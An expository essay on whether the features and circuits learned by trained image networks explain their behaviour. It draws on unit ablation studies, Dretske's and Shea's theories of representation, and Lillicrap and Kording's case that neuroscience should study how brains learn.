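# Whether learned representations explain why neural networks behave as they do, and what this means for understanding brains

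## Neural networks, their training and what counts as a representation

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through many simple, connected units. To make a modern network that can tell a cat from a dog, programmers write a short procedure that adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) until the outputs are mostly right, rather than writing the rules themselves. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network consists of millions of weights.

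Researchers can inspect every one of those weights and every intermediate number the network computes for a given photograph. Yet Lillicrap and Kording could not say how such a network classifies an image as a cat or a dog, except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic, and they knew nobody who could. Researchers have since worked out how parts of some image networks operate. The puzzle also interests neuroscientists, because brains learn much of what they do and are far harder to inspect.

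### Units, weights and gradient descent

Each unit in a network computes one number, its activity. It takes the activities of the units that feed it, multiplies each by the weight of the connection, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice, the rectified linear unit, replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum alone:

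activity = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Units are arranged in layers. Pixel values enter the first layer, each layer feeds the next, and the last gives a score for every possible label. Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that a unit applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Its output is therefore a map, with high values wherever the matching pattern occurs. Weights are easy to confuse with activity, but after training the weights stay fixed while the activity changes with each photograph.

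Training starts from random weights, which give useless outputs. To improve on them the designer needs an objective, a formula that sums up in one number, the loss, how wrong the outputs are. Gradient descent then changes each weight a little in whichever direction lowers the loss:

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step.

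A single unit with inputs 1 and 2, weights 0.5 and 0.25, and no bias outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. If the correct output is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, then L = ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5. The derivative of this loss with respect to each weight is the error (output minus target, here −1) times that weight's input, which gives −1 and −2. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weights move to 0.6 and 0.45. The same inputs now give 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5, and the loss drops to 0.125. The second weight moved twice as far as the first because its input was twice as large, and the calculation would be the same whatever the inputs meant.

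In a network with many layers, an algorithm called backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to find the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, working backwards from the last layer. The training program usually averages these derivatives over a small batch of examples, uses the average to adjust the weights, and moves on to the next batch, repeating this many thousands of times.

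### The recipe, the data and the weights

Arguments about what explains a neural network's behaviour depend on distinguishing the training recipe, the data and the learned weights, since people loosely call each of them "the network". The designers write the training recipe, which consists of the architecture (the number and kind of layers and how they are connected), the objective and the learning rule, here gradient descent. They also choose the data, which are the training examples, but the content of a million photographs comes from the world. Training produces the learned weights from the recipe, the data and the random starting point.

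Lillicrap and Kording point out that well-known machine learning papers already follow this division. These papers describe the architecture, loss function and learning rule in a few equations and refer the reader to the data, but do not explain the weights one by one. They think neuroscience should set the same priorities, partly because a recipe is short enough for a person to grasp, while the learned weights may not compress into anything comparable.

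Song, Yang and Wang (2016) observe in *Training Excitatory-Inhibitory Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks* that training specifies the output the designer wants but not how the network produces it. Finding out how requires examining the network's internal workings.

### Looking inside a scene classifier

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16, a standard design with 13 convolutional layers followed by three layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer before. It was trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" or "airfield".

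The researchers wanted to know what, if anything, each unit responds to. For each unit, they found the activity level it exceeds at only 1% of image positions and marked the regions above that level. They compared those regions with the output of a separate vision model that outlines 1,825 objects, parts, materials and colours. They scored each match as the area where the unit's regions and the outlined concept overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, they found units that matched 51 classes of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours.

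A property of the input that a unit responds to in this way is a feature. Unit 150 responds to airplanes. The training labels included airfields, hangars and runways but not airplanes, and such scenes do not always contain an airplane, so neither the recipe nor the labels specify the feature directly. The match is loose, with an overlap score of 9.0%, though Bau and colleagues count any score above 4% as a match. A feature can also be spread across several units. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines features as directions in the space of a layer's activity, which are weighted combinations of units. A single unit is the simplest case.

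Decoding means predicting some variable from internal activity. Bau and colleagues tested unit 150 on photographs from a different collection, ImageNet, which has two classes of airplane. The rule "airplane if the unit's peak activity exceeds 23.4" distinguished airplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. More often, researchers fit a linear decoder, which uses a weighted sum of many units' activity. The choice of decoder greatly affects what can be decoded. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) notes that the signals leaving the eye contain enough information to identify an object, but a linear decoder cannot extract it until later stages of the visual system have reformatted it.

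However good the decoder, it shows only that the information is there. The rest of the network might ignore it. To find out, a researcher has to make an intervention: change the activity or the weights and see what happens to the behaviour. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero, left everything else alone, and did not retrain. The four units whose individual removal did most damage to "ski resort" turned out to be ones that match snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers picked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing them in groups on images they had held back:

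| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units lowered accuracy over all 365 scenes only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.6%. The damage was specific to ski resorts, and the team found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment for every other scene.

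An average can hide this kind of effect, so what experimenters learn from an intervention depends on which behaviour they measure. Some earlier work had concluded that highly selective units contribute little or may even do harm, and that studying them could mislead researchers. But *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing a single unit lowered overall accuracy on 365 kinds of place only from 50.6% to 50.4%, while accuracy fell by 23% for "youth hostel" and by 15% for "bedroom".

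Removing a unit shows that it matters, but not how it works. Explaining that requires identifying the circuit, a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together carry out a computation. Olah and colleagues traced several circuits in another image classifier, InceptionV1. One of its units responds to cars because the weights leading into it are positive for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across units that mostly respond to dogs. This is an example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

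### When activity counts as a representation

Researchers disagree about whether any of this counts as "representation". Olah and colleagues use the word for the whole space of a layer's activity, whatever it contains. Respondents to the survey in *Neural Representation. A Survey-Based Analysis of the Notion* gave about as many definitions as there were replies, though all but one required both a neural component and something in the environment for it to relate to.

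Baker and colleagues sort the existing uses of "representation" into three levels. The most permissive counts any internal state that carries information about something as representing it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. A stricter use requires the information to be relevant to the system's goals and in a format the system could exploit, which a linear decoder is supposed to test. The strictest requires that the system actually use the information.

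Many neuroscientists use a practical test for representation, which *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes. A pattern of activity counts as a representation insofar as one can reliably decode the expected content from it and altering it changes the system's behaviour in the expected way. The threshold result for unit 150 meets only the decoding condition. The ski resort units come closer to meeting both, since they match things found at ski resorts and removing them impairs recognition of ski resorts in particular. However, a loss of accuracy is weak evidence about what a unit represents, because removing a unit that represented something else common at ski resorts would cause the same loss.

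Switching units on is more informative. Bau and colleagues did this in a second kind of network, which generates pictures of scenes. When they activated 20 units that match doors, a door appeared where one made sense, such as in place of a window, but not in the sky or on a tree.

What "reliably decode" demands can be stated more exactly. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, do it with information theory. Let s be the feature in the world and r the neural response. The entropy H(s) measures how uncertain one is about s before looking at r, and the mutual information I(s; r) measures how much of that uncertainty a look at r removes. Then

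sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Sensitivity and specificity both run from 0 to 1. High sensitivity means one can infer the feature from the response, and high specificity means little besides the feature makes the response vary. As a rough example, let r be the yes-or-no answer from unit 150's threshold. Suppose half the photographs show an airplane and the errors are split equally between photographs with and without one. H(s) is then 1 bit, and an answer that is right 85.6% of the time removes about 0.4 bits of that uncertainty, so the sensitivity is about 0.4.

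A respectable score can still come from the wrong feature. If most airplane photographs also show open sky, a unit that responds to sky will pass for an airplane detector. Pohl and colleagues therefore add invariance, which is high when the response does not depend on other features (n) once s is fixed:

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

The sky unit would fail here, because among airplane photographs its activity would still rise and fall with the amount of sky. Their last requirement, functionality, is that later processes use the information. No quantity computed from correlations can establish that, so intervention is needed again.

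### How neuroscientists study brains

Interventions are much harder to carry out in a brain. Neuroscientists rely mainly on recordings, stimulation, lesions and wiring maps, and each has limits. Recordings show which activity goes with which stimulus or action. In the middle temporal area (MT), a region of visual cortex, they show cells that respond preferentially to motion in particular directions. But Pohl and colleagues stress that some other, unrecorded activity may be driving both the cells and the behaviour. Baker and colleagues add that functional MRI, which tracks activity indirectly through blood oxygen, can miss signals that are very local or very brief. Stimulation and lesions can test for cause. When experimenters in 1990 stimulated MT cells that share a preferred direction, monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. Chemical damage to MT impairs the perception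 of motion specifically. But both methods often affect a whole region at once, so it is unclear which cells mattered and what exactly their activity represented. Wiring maps show which cells connect to which, but not the signals that pass between them. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the exact pattern of connections is mostly learned, much like the weights of a network.

None of these limits applies to an artificial network. Song and colleagues recommend trained networks as stand-ins for biological circuits because a researcher has complete access to the activity and the connections and can change either at will. Full access has not by itself explained why networks behave as they do, so two questions remain. The first is whether a network's behaviour is explained by the features and circuits in its trained weights, by the training recipe and data that produced them, or by some combination.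 The second is what carries over to brains. If networks are easier to understand because people know the training recipe, neuroscientists have reason to concentrate on learning and development. If they are easier to understand because researchers can inspect and alter every part, neuroscientists have more to gain from better ways to record from brains and intervene in them.

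## Two questions about where a behaviour comes from

Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "dog" may want to know which units the photograph activated and how their activity raised the score for "dog". Or they may want to know how the network came to have weights that turn such a photograph into that label. A complete answer to either question can leave the other unanswered. Biologists and philosophers faced the same ambiguity in explaining animal behaviour, and their ways of dealing with it apply fairly well to networks.

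### Proximate and ultimate causes

In *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire set off south on the night of 25 August. He listed four causes and thought them equally legitimate:

- The warbler eats insects and would starve in New Hampshire in winter.
- Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues from the environment. The screech owl nesting next to it has no such constitution and stays put.
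- The days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to migrate.
- A mass of cold air passed over the area that day.

Mayr called the last two proximate causes, the immediate conditions acting on the bird's physiology. The winter food shortage and the bird's genetic constitution are ultimate causes, which natural selection built into the species over thousands of generations. He held that a complete understanding needs both kinds of cause.

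Mayr also thought that biologists could have avoided many heated arguments by noticing that one side meant proximate causes and the other ultimate ones. He quotes the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who objected to earlier writers explaining the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb pointed out that feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole, which cannot live on land, makes its legs grow. But the experiment identifies what triggers the growth, and selection for life on land could still be why thyroid gland has that effect. Arguments about networks can go wrong in the same way. Showing that silencing a unit changes the network's label does not refute the claim that the label comes from the training photographs.

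Mayr's ultimate causes are evolutionary, whereas a network's history looks more like the learning of a single animal. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated evolution from individual development in *On Aims and Methods of Ethology* (1963). He asked four questions about any behaviour: what its physiological causes are, what survival value it has, how it evolved, and how it develops in the individual. For a network, the training run corresponds to individual development. The closest thing to evolution is the process by which engineers tried earlier designs and kept the ones that worked.

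Evolution and individual experience contribute to behaviour in different proportions, as two of Mayr's other birds illustrate. A young cowbird grows up in the nest of another species but inherits a specific target, and seeks out cowbirds as soon as it is independent, without ever having seen one. A newly hatched goose inherits only the capacity to acquire a target, and accepts as its parent the first moving object it can follow. An image classifier's training recipe is more like the goose's inheritance, because it does not specify what a dog looks like. An account of how the network came to recognise dogs therefore has to include the data as well as the recipe.

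### Triggering and structuring causes

The philosopher Fred Dretske drew a related distinction between triggering and structuring causes in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), with learning as his main case. His later paper *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior* (2004) defines a triggering cause as an event that the effect regularly follows, and a structuring cause as whatever makes the triggering cause produce that effect. For example, moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and the programming are the structuring causes.

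Lockery and Stich (1989) give another example in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. A friend's garage door opens by itself on a warm day. The warmth bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the motor. No amount of further physical detail about this process would explain why the thermostat controls the garage door and not the furnace. Perhaps the friend wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or wired it that way as a joke.

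Dretske drew the distinction to solve a problem about meaning. If nerve impulses and muscles account for every bodily movement, it is hard to see how the meaning of a person's beliefs could affect what the person does. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, gives the example of an opera singer whose voice shatters a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but it may have nothing to do with the glass breaking. Units in a network raise the same problem, since the arithmetic is the same whether a unit's activity stands for snouts or for nothing.

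Dretske accepted that meaning triggers nothing, and argued that it can still be part of the reason why a system is wired as it is. He treated a behaviour as a process in which an internal state C causes a movement M, and asked why C causes M and not some other movement. His answer starts from indication. C indicates a condition F in the world if F is always present when C occurs, given fixed background conditions:

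P(F | C) = 1

A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year. In a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain that year. One state usually indicates many things, and by definition indication is never wrong. Representation requires more than indication. According to Dretske, an internal state C represents a condition F only if learning gave C control over a movement M because C indicated F. C then has the function of indicating F, and because it can fail to perform that function, it can misrepresent.

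His standard example is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. Before training, some state in the rat's brain already indicates that the light is on, but it does not cause the rat to press the lever. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on and gets food. As this repeats, the state comes to cause pressing. If the state had not indicated the light, it would not have coincided with the times when pressing brought food, and it would not have come to cause pressing. What the state indicates therefore affects what the rat does.

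The case for this account is strongest when two animals differ. Lockery and Stich imagine a rat that presses the lever when the light goes on and an identical twin that does not. A complete description of the path from eye to paw in each rat would show how they differ now, but they differ because of what happened to each of them and what the light signalled at the time.

Lockery and Stich also checked whether any nervous system learns in the way Dretske's account requires, and found the clearest case in the sea slug *Aplysia*. Touching the slug's siphon, a fleshy spout, excites sensory neurons that connect directly to the motor neurons that withdraw the gill. When experimenters paired the activity of one sensory neuron with a shock to the tail, the gill's response to that neuron grew stronger, but its response to an unpaired sensory neuron did not. Learning strengthened the existing connection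 between the sensory and motor neurons, much as gradient descent changes a weight.

### Shea's version

*Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea, 2018) starts from what the whole system is for. Some systems achieve an outcome robustly, meaning across a range of inputs and circumstances, because a stabilising process such as natural selection or learning with feedback has favoured that outcome. Shea calls producing such an outcome the system's task function, which determines which outputs count as successes. An internal state represents a feature of the world if its correlation with that feature helps explain how the system succeeds at the task.

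Shea's account differs from Dretske's in two ways that matter for networks. The correlation need not be perfect, and a state need not drive a movement directly, because Shea asks what the state contributes to an internal process, or algorithm, that serves the task. He sets aside conscious states, beliefs and desires, and aims to account for the simpler representations that cognitive scientists find in, for example, the control of walking. A unit in an image classifier is a better candidate for that kind of representation than for a belief.

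### A snout unit

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a hidden unit (one that lies between the input and the output) has activity h = 1 when a photograph shows a snout and h = 0 when it does not. A weight v connects it to an output for "dog", and for the moment no other unit contributes. The output turns the score s = v × h into a probability that the photograph shows a dog:

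p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The label y is 1 for a dog and 0 for anything else. The usual loss for yes-or-no labels is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Its derivative with respect to the score is p − y, which serves as the error signal. As in the earlier example with squared error, the derivative for the weight is the error times the weight's input, here the unit's activity, so gradient descent changes v by

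η × (y − p) × h

Suppose there are ten photographs of animals, five of them dogs. The unit is active for four of the dogs (the fifth has its back to the camera) and for one of the other animals, a fox. If the weight v starts at 0, p is 0.5 for every photograph. Each of the four dogs raises the weight by 0.5η, and the fox lowers it by 0.5η. The other five photographs have no effect because h is 0. Averaged over all ten, the weight rises by 0.15η. If the unit had been active for equal numbers of dogs and other animals, the weight would have stayed at 0.

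Further steps raise the weight until p reaches 0.8 on the photographs where the unit is active, because four out of five of those show dogs. The weight settles at v = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, the logarithm of the odds that a photograph shows a dog when the unit is active.

Both questions now have exact answers. This photograph gets a probability of 0.8 because it shows a snout, which makes h equal to 1, and because v is 1.39. Training set v to 1.39 because the unit's activity predicted "dog" that well. Rupert, who builds on Dretske, names backpropagation as one of the processes that can turn a mere indicator into a mental representation. The unit doesn't meet Dretske's strict definition of indication, because the fox also activates it, but its correlation with dogs is enough on Shea's account.

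The rat had a state that indicated the light before training began, but a hidden unit starts with random incoming weights and has to become a snout detector. While the unit is active, the derivative for an incoming weight is (p − y) × v × x, where x is the input that the weight multiplies. If v is 0, the incoming weights do not change. What the unit responds to and what it influences therefore develop together, so "recruiting an indicator" is only a rough description. The explanation still has the form Dretske wanted, because the correlation between snouts and dogs in the data drives both changes.

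### Snouts or fur

Most photographs that show a snout also show fur, so the unit's activity indicates both, and it is unclear which one the unit represents. The formula for v does not help, because it depends only on the error and the activity, not on what caused the activity.

Lockery and Stich press this point against Dretske with an example from his own book. Monarch butterflies usually taste foul because they store a noxious substance from the plants they eat. A bird that has eaten some learns to avoid monarchs, and also avoids viceroys, which look the same but are harmless. The state that makes the bird turn away correlates with monarchs, with monarchs and viceroys together, and with foul-tasting monarchs. Dretske's rule is that the state represents whichever of these explains why the bird learned to turn away, which Lockery and Stich take to be the foul-tasting monarchs. They find this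 odd, because a rat that gets food on only some flashes would then represent only those flashes, although it cannot tell them from the others and keeps pressing for all of them. But if a state represents everything that activates it, it can never be wrong. Similarly, the snout unit's response to the fox is a mistake only if the unit represents dogs' snouts rather than snouts in general.

Rupert's account of Dretske contains a partial reply. Suppose someone sometimes mistakes horses for cows, so that the same internal state is active for both and leads the person to fetch a milking stool. Fetching the stool is useful only when the animal is a cow, so the history of success favours "cow" over "cow or horse" as what the state represents.

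Training can separate snouts from fur in the same way if some photographs show one without the other. If the hidden unit has one input for snouts and one for fur, a photograph of a fur coat labelled "not dog" lowers the fur weight and leaves the snout weight unchanged, because the snout input is 0. A photograph of a hairless dog raises the snout weight and leaves the fur weight unchanged. After enough such photographs, the unit responds mainly to snouts, and the training record contains the errors that caused this.

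If snouts and fur always occur together in the training photographs, nothing in the training history determines which of them the unit represents. An experimenter can still test whether the unit in the trained network responds to a picture of a fur coat. The result would show how the unit behaves now, but not whether training selected it for fur rather than snouts.

Lockery and Stich conclude that Dretske's account is too coarse for human beliefs, since believing that an insect is a monarch differs from believing that it is a monarch or a viceroy. They still think it is useful for explaining animal behaviour. The same coarse standard seems right for a hidden unit, because the facts may not support a description more precise than "snout or fur".

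### Credit shared among many units

In a real network, many units contribute to the score, so s = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + …, and the error signal depends on the total. Suppose a second unit responds to floppy ears and is active on exactly the same photographs as the snout unit (so the fox has floppy ears too). If both weights start at 0, they rise together until they sum to 1.39, at about 0.69 each. But if the ear unit learned first and its weight is already 1.39, the errors on those photographs average out to zero, so the snout unit's weight never grows, even though that unit's activity predicts dogs just as well. A unit's influence therefore depends not only on what it indicates, but also on what the other units have learned and when.

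Many units also carry more than one kind of information. Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks to classify two features of the same input, one easy and one hard. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more strongly to the easy one. It would be arbitrary to say that learning selected such a unit for any one thing.

Dretske's C does not have to be a single unit, however. It can be a pattern of activity across a layer, in line with the definition of a feature as a direction in activity space. With equal numbers of dogs and other animals and all the outgoing weights at 0, the first training step changes the whole list of weights by

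(η/4) × (average activity for dogs − average activity for other animals)

For the snout unit this is η × (0.8 − 0.2)/4 = 0.15η, as before. Training gives the pattern influence because it distinguishes dogs from other animals. The structuring explanation still holds, but for the pattern as a whole. It does not show how to divide the pattern into parts such as snouts and ears. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find that out.

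A single state can also contribute to many behaviours. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, points out that someone who believes they have been insulted may do nothing, return the insult, strike the offender or plot revenge, depending on their other beliefs and desires. If the belief got its content from a link to one movement, that content could not explain the other responses. Ludwig considers a revised account in which learning fits a state for a role among many other states, but doubts that simple reinforcement could achieve this.

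Backpropagation comes closer, because it changes a hidden unit's incoming weights according to the unit's effect on the whole network, given what the other units are doing. When the unit feeds several outputs, the derivative of the loss with respect to its activity is the sum of each output's error times the weight connecting the unit to that output. In a deeper network, the calculation also includes the units between the hidden unit and the outputs. The reply covers only behaviour that training has shaped. If engineers later connect the same unit to a new output, its training on dogs explains why it responds to snouts, but not why it affects the new output.

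### Structures that outlast their role

Ludwig notes that explaining how C came to cause M does not establish that C still causes M. Naomi Saphra raises a similar worry about trained networks in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Some features of a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or side effects of training. Others may have mattered only as a basis for something that developed later, just as sensitivity to light had to come before complex eyes. A researcher who looks only at the final weights can easily mistake any of these features for an essential part of the network.

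The snout unit shows how a leftover could survive. Suppose that late in training its incoming weights change so much that no photograph activates it any more. Then h and the derivative for v are always 0, so plain gradient descent leaves v at 1.39. (Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and would slowly remove v.) The network would still have a strong connection from a former snout detector to "dog", and its training history would explain how the connection formed, but the connection would have no effect on the network's output. Experiments that compare copies of a network saved at different stages of training could test whether real networks contain such remnants.

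An intervention identifies the leftover unit, because forcing its activity to zero changes nothing. The case is compatible with Dretske's account, which concerns states that gained control of behaviour through learning and still have it. But history alone cannot establish that a state still has that control. Saphra herself holds that causal claims require interventions, and that researchers can support some simple claims without looking at training, such as the claim that a neuron is active when a certain property is present.

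Ludwig has a deeper objection to Dretske's use of history. On Dretske's account, a state has the function of indicating snouts only once learning has given it control of behaviour, so having that function cannot explain how the state gained control. It gained control because it indicated snouts earlier, during learning. Ludwig adds that if someone had existed for only five minutes, and so had no history of learning, people would still readily explain his actions by his reasons.

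The equivalent for networks is a set of weights that arose by chance and exactly matches a trained network's. The two networks would give the same output for every photograph, so history doesn't help explain what produces the output now. For the chance network, nothing would explain why v is 1.39 and not 0, and, on Dretske's view, there would be no basis for calling its response to the fox a mistake. Researchers who study networks give up little by accepting Ludwig's point. They can still say that the weight is large because the unit's activity predicted dogs during training, but they cannot also say that the unit's being about snouts affects the label in some further way, beyond its activity and its weights.

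## The view that we should study how a network is trained, not what it has learned

With one invented unit and ten photographs, it takes a few lines of arithmetic to show how a weight affects a label and how training set that weight. With millions of weights, nobody can follow either calculation in full. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying the training recipe, in brains as well as in networks. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

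1. People understand a system only if they have a compact description of it.
2. The training recipe has a compact description.
3. The learned weights do not, because they store knowledge about a complicated world.
4. Brains also store what they learn from that world.
5. Neuroscientists should therefore ask how the brain learns to work, instead of how it works.

### Understanding and compression

Lillicrap and Kording say little in defence of the first premise. They report that people who build networks feel they need a compact description, and add that one is useful because someone who knows the recipe can vary it to solve other problems. They also allow that humans or other intelligent beings might find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description.

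The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has made the link between understanding and compression more precise. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises his view that people understand something better if they can produce more information about it from less stored information. Someone who knows that every number in a table is twice the one beside it understands the table better than someone who has memorised the entries.

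*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) connects this idea to large language models, which learn to predict the next word of a text. Any program that predicts text well can also compress it, by storing only corrections to its guesses. A trained model has therefore captured regularities in its training text. But a model can be small compared with a library and still be far too large for a person to take in, and Lillicrap and Kording are concerned with what people can understand.

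The recipe easily meets that standard. It fits in a few pages of code using a library such as PyTorch, and students learn to understand it in a university course. By Wilkenfeld's measure, however, the recipe alone gives little information about the trained network, because producing the weights also requires the training data, which can take up far more space than the weights. A million photographs of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 gigabytes, while 100 million weights of four bytes each take up 0.4 gigabytes.

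Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can absorb a million photographs. They propose dividing the account into compact principles and a mass of data, and hope people can understand how the principles turn the data into a working network. The principles describe this process compactly, but they leave out the data, which largely determine the resulting network.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

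The third premise carries most of the argument, and Lillicrap and Kording introduce it with two games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows just three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. To estimate how many reasonably probable games of Go there are, Lillicrap and Kording assume 800 moves with 100 possibilities at each:

100⁸⁰⁰ = 10¹⁶⁰⁰

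Knowledge that excludes half of these games leaves 5 × 10¹⁵⁹⁹, and getting down to a single game would take about 5,300 such halvings.

A game can have a huge number of possible plays and still have a short winning strategy. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps, and one short calculation finds a winning move whenever there is one. The calculation works for any number of heaps and counters, so the number of possible games can grow without limit while the strategy stays the same length. Better evidence that Go has no short strategy is that many people have tried to distil it into instruction books, largely without success. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the rules of good play have a heavy tail, meaning that whichever few rules a player learns, the rest still contain a lot of information about how to improve.

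Lillicrap and Kording point to attempts to shrink image classifiers, for example through distillation, in which engineers train a small network to imitate a large one. They report that, as of 2019, engineers could not readily get networks that classify ImageNet photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, with one possible exception. A list of 100,000 numbers is no more readable than a list of millions. Attempts to put networks into a form that people could read were unsuccessful even for recognising handwritten digits, a much easier task.

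Lillicrap and Kording argue that trained networks are hard to describe briefly because the world they deal with is complex. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts do not follow from any principle, and people are presumably not born knowing them. Humans recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and seem to store more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A system that matches human performance has to store such knowledge somewhere, and a short description of the system would omit most of it. They expect compact models to succeed only where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes on a target while the head turns.

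The balloon example is persuasive about what a network stores, but less so about how the network uses it. Nobody can compress the numbers in a telephone directory much, but alphabetical order explains how people find any of them. A trained network could likewise store thousands of unrelated facts and retrieve them all in a similar way.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also gives a reason to expect some compressible structure in the weights. (Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained networks.) It argues that a network that performs well on new inputs must have learned regularities in its training data, and that systems with such structure are compressible. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would have no basis for labelling new ones. So one cannot infer from the complexity of the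 world that the weights contain nothing compact. However, people may not be able to read this structure, and it may not account for most of what the network does.

### The comparison with a gas

Many neuroscientists hope for a description of the brain at a level between single cells and behaviour, and physics seems to offer a precedent. Nobody can describe every atom in a gas, but a few variables such as temperature and pressure are enough to predict accurately how it behaves.

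Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison fails because the atoms in a gas are identical, exchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry the effects of experiences going back to birth. Swapping two atoms in a gas changes nothing, but if the incoming weights of a snout unit and a wheel unit were swapped and their outgoing weights left in place, cars would raise the score for "dog". Lillicrap and Kording also argue that no compact model could do what a brain does in an environment that has no compact description.

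Some artificial networks do allow summaries of this kind. Zavatone-Veth, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Summary statistics of learning link changing neural representations to behavior*, review theories that predict how a network's performance changes during training from a small set of averages. In the simplest case, a single unit with D random inputs learns to give the same answers as a "teacher" unit with fixed weights. If w stands for the learner's weights and w* for the teacher's, the two averages are

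Q = (1/D) × Σ wᵢ²

R = (1/D) × Σ wᵢw*ᵢ

Q measures the size of the learner's weights, and R measures how well they line up with the teacher's. When D is large, a pair of equations predicts how Q and R change during training, and together they determine how often the learner is wrong on new inputs. If the answers are yes or no and the teacher's weights have an average square of 1, a standard formula gives

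error rate = arccos(R / √Q) / π

With Q = 1 and R = 0.5, the learner gets a third of new inputs wrong. When R reaches 0.9, the error rate falls to about 14%. The same formula applies whether the learner has a thousand weights or a million.

However, R measures how much the learner has learned from its teacher, not what it has learned. Two learners with completely different teachers can have the same Q and R.

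Theories of wide networks with many layers use larger summaries. These are tables of how similar each layer's activity is for every pair of inputs, along with matching tables for the gradients. Together with the errors in the outputs, the tables determine how the outputs change during training. They are small compared with a network of unlimited width, but they grow with the square of the number of inputs, and a million photographs form about 500 billion pairs. The tables therefore contain much of the complexity that Lillicrap and Kording attribute to the world.

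Zavatone-Veth and colleagues add that their models treat neurons as exchangeable, whereas real brains have distinct cell types and a spatial layout that may matter for learning. The comparison with a gas looks more useful for explaining how performance improves than Lillicrap and Kording allowed, but it is much less useful for explaining what a particular network has learned.

### Looking for the brain's training recipe

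To support the fourth premise, Lillicrap and Kording point out that connections throughout the brain change with experience, and that these changes let animals perform well on new tasks. Much of the brain's wiring should then be as hard to describe as a network's weights. They expect the inherited part, including the anatomy and the learning rules, to be simpler, partly because the genome can hold only limited information.

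Neuroscientists could follow this advice with their existing methods. Those who map the brain's wiring could focus more on large-scale anatomy and repeated patterns, which genes probably specify, and less on exactly which cell connects to which. Those who stimulate cells could target the signals that guide learning. Those who record activity could ask what objective, architecture and learning process would have produced it.

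Richards and colleagues, including Lillicrap and Kording, turned similar ideas into a research programme in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). They proposed describing the brain's algorithms in terms of architectures, objectives and learning rules, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) explains. Marblestone, Wayne and Kording had already suggested in *Toward an Integration of Deep Learning and Neuroscience* (2016) that the brain optimises many objectives, which differ between brain areas and change over development. In *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?* (2020), Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield ask what future neuroscience research should look for if a system learns its computations from experience, and the programme suggests one answer.

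An objective is not visible in a recording, so researchers have to infer it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* considers three ways to do this:

- Train networks on different objectives and see which ones develop representations like the brain's.
- Study the brain's reward systems, using what is known about how artificial agents learn from rewards.
- Catalogue the objectives that evolution built into animals long ago.

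In *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021) propose a method for calculating which rewards would make the observed responses of a network's neurons optimal. They assume that each neuron responds in a way that helps drive the network towards "rewarded" states. The inferred rewards can be used to predict how the network should adapt if its surroundings or structure change, and experimenters could test these predictions.

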